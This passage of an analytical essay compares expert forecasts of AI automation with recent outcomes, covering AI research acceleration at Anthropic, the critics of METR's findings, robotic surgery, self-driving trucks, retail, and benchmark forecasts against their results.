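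The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of them extrapolate from a short run of data from the same company. The group's own model had also failed a test. In August, even its most aggressive version had given a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. Lifland and colleagues list possible reasons for the error but reach no firm conclusion.

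Their forecasts have changed a lot in a short time. Early in 2026, the group's Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, which they later revised to 75%. By November, the group thought that AI's effect on the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

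### The sceptics' case

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative because Anthropic redacted it, including its reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. METR disclosed the redactions and could still publish its overall conclusions, but readers have to trust its judgement on that point.

The published speedup also depends heavily on how one analyses the benchmarks, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times. It falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

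Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule out the sceptical view that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz considers that view a valid reading of the data on publicly released models alone.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. It is unclear how well that evidence applies to messier work, which is common in research and includes deciding what to study and noticing that an apparently good result is wrong. Lorica still finds the central result significant, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

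Even people who expect very fast progress disagree about whether a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance somewhat below 50% and warns that some people are overreacting to METR's report. He would still be surprised if nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028.

These doubts are mostly about whether automating the job will take one more year or several, so they do little to support the survey's date. Even if the AI Futures Project's forecast is a decade too early, AI researchers would become fully automatable in 2037, more than 15 years before the date forecast in the 2023 survey. The survey's date would be right only if the part of the job AI can't yet do took another quarter of a century to automate, even with help from AI that already leads a quarter of the work at one major company.

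### Surgery

Surgery has changed much less. In July 2025, a team led by Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot trained on videos of surgeons had carried out one stage of a gallbladder removal without anyone at the controls. In this 17-step stage, the robot finds, clips and cuts a duct and an artery. It succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders in the test, though it took longer than a surgeon.

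Eight successes in eight attempts don't show that the robot is reliable enough for hospital use, because a robot that fails 31% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The organs were also outside the animals' bodies, whereas a living patient breathes and bleeds, and the surgeon has to deal with whatever goes wrong.

The experiment shows that a machine can learn a long sequence of delicate movements and correct its own mistakes. But it covers only one stage of a common operation, and full automation would require machines to perform the whole range of surgery, decide when to operate and handle emergencies. The result is consistent with both the 2016 forecast of 2053 and the later date that respondents gave in 2023.

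### Trucking and retail

In the 2016 aggregate forecast, truck driving had an even chance of being fully automatable by 2027. Aurora, an American self-driving truck company, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025 with nobody in the driver's seat. Within weeks it put a human observer back in the seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, although Aurora said the truck could drive safely without one.

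If Aurora was right, the observer is a matter of deployment and doesn't count under the survey's definition. The route is a bigger limitation. Dallas to Houston is a long drive on a familiar highway in a warm state, but truck drivers also cross mountains in snow, reverse into cramped loading bays and secure their loads. A machine could be better and cheaper than people on such highways years before it could do the whole job.

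2027 looks somewhat early for the whole occupation but reasonable for its easiest large part. A date given a 50% chance should turn out too early about half the time, so missing it by a few years would not make the forecast bad. Respondents to the later surveys gave later dates, apparently because they had noticed the slow progress.

Experts surveyed in 2016 expected AI to be able to do a retail salesperson's job by 2031, so it is too early to score that forecast. Evidence from stores can mislead because much of their apparent automation doesn't replace the worker with a machine, as with self-checkouts, where customers do the cashier's job without pay.

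A better test was Amazon's system of cameras and sensors that let customers pick up groceries and leave without stopping to pay. In 2024, Amazon decided to remove it from its larger US supermarkets. That was a decision about adoption, but if cost was the reason, it is also evidence against feasibility, which ESPAI defines as requiring machines to work more cheaply than people.

Retail sales work could still be automated faster than trucking. AI can already discuss with a customer which washing machine to buy, and many sales take place online, where no salesperson has to handle the product. A salesperson in a shop also tidies displays, finds sizes and watches for theft, so whether the 2031 forecast holds for the whole job may depend on progress in robotics.

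### The record of other recent forecasts

Mathematics is only one case, and ESPAI's predicted dates for automating whole jobs will take years to check. Shorter-term forecasts give a broader picture of how experts tend to err. Todd compared 18 months of these forecasts with what happened and found that nearly everyone had underestimated how fast AI would progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts did so to a lesser degree.

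Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. By Todd's rough rule, whatever they promised in six months should have been expected to take six to 18 months. Discounting their claims heavily would have produced worse forecasts over this period. This weakens a common objection to evidence from AI companies, that they exaggerate to please investors, which may be true.

Coding forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) were also too low. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best score on a benchmark of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. However, according to a reader's comment on the institute's article, the problem set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, so each problem was worth almost seven percentage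 points.

Forecasts can be much more accurate when the deadline is close. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, most of them early in their careers and expecting rapid progress, predicted results for the end of 2025.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine learning problems (RE-Bench) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
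| Professional cybersecurity competitions (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecast was almost exact for two of the five benchmarks, too high for one and too low for the other two. Half of these forecasters expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, far earlier than ESPAI's respondents, but they did no better on the near-term questions than those who expected it later. Accuracy about next year's test scores is therefore apparently weak evidence of accuracy about the last jobs to be automated.

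AI can also do well on a benchmark long before it can do the job the benchmark is supposed to represent. On RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches a baseline set by human experts, AI had passed that baseline by the end of 2025. Yet nine months later, Claude did no part of Anthropic's research fully autonomously. Epoch AI notes that the benchmark's problems are tidy and provide quick feedback, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once.

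AI companies' revenue grew much faster than forecasters expected, and AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, compared with the 4% that most had predicted. But Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026, so employers can evidently buy a lot of AI before it visibly reduces employment.

### Whether a long tail remains

The results in mathematics cast more doubt on which tasks respondents thought were hardest than on the idea that some tasks are much harder than the rest. Respondents expected solving a famous open problem to be among the last tasks AI would manage, and about three years later AI had helped solve one. This makes it harder to trust their forecast that research and computing jobs will be automated last. Moravec's paradox would predict the contrast with surgery.

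A tail of difficult tasks could still exist in work that no benchmark covers. Todd's scoring mostly concerns tests and totals, which can look finished while those tasks remain. In AI research, they might be the parts that still need a person when Claude leads a project. Over the next year or two, Anthropic's figures on full autonomy should therefore be more informative than another rise in the share of code that Claude writes.

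Slow progress in physical work doesn't prove that physical jobs will be automated long after others. Robots may be only several years behind software, and if AI takes over AI research, it could also speed up the design and training of robots. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Even if it does, surgeons, truck drivers and shop assistants would still have the physical part of their jobs, and it would be unclear how long the AI would need to learn it.
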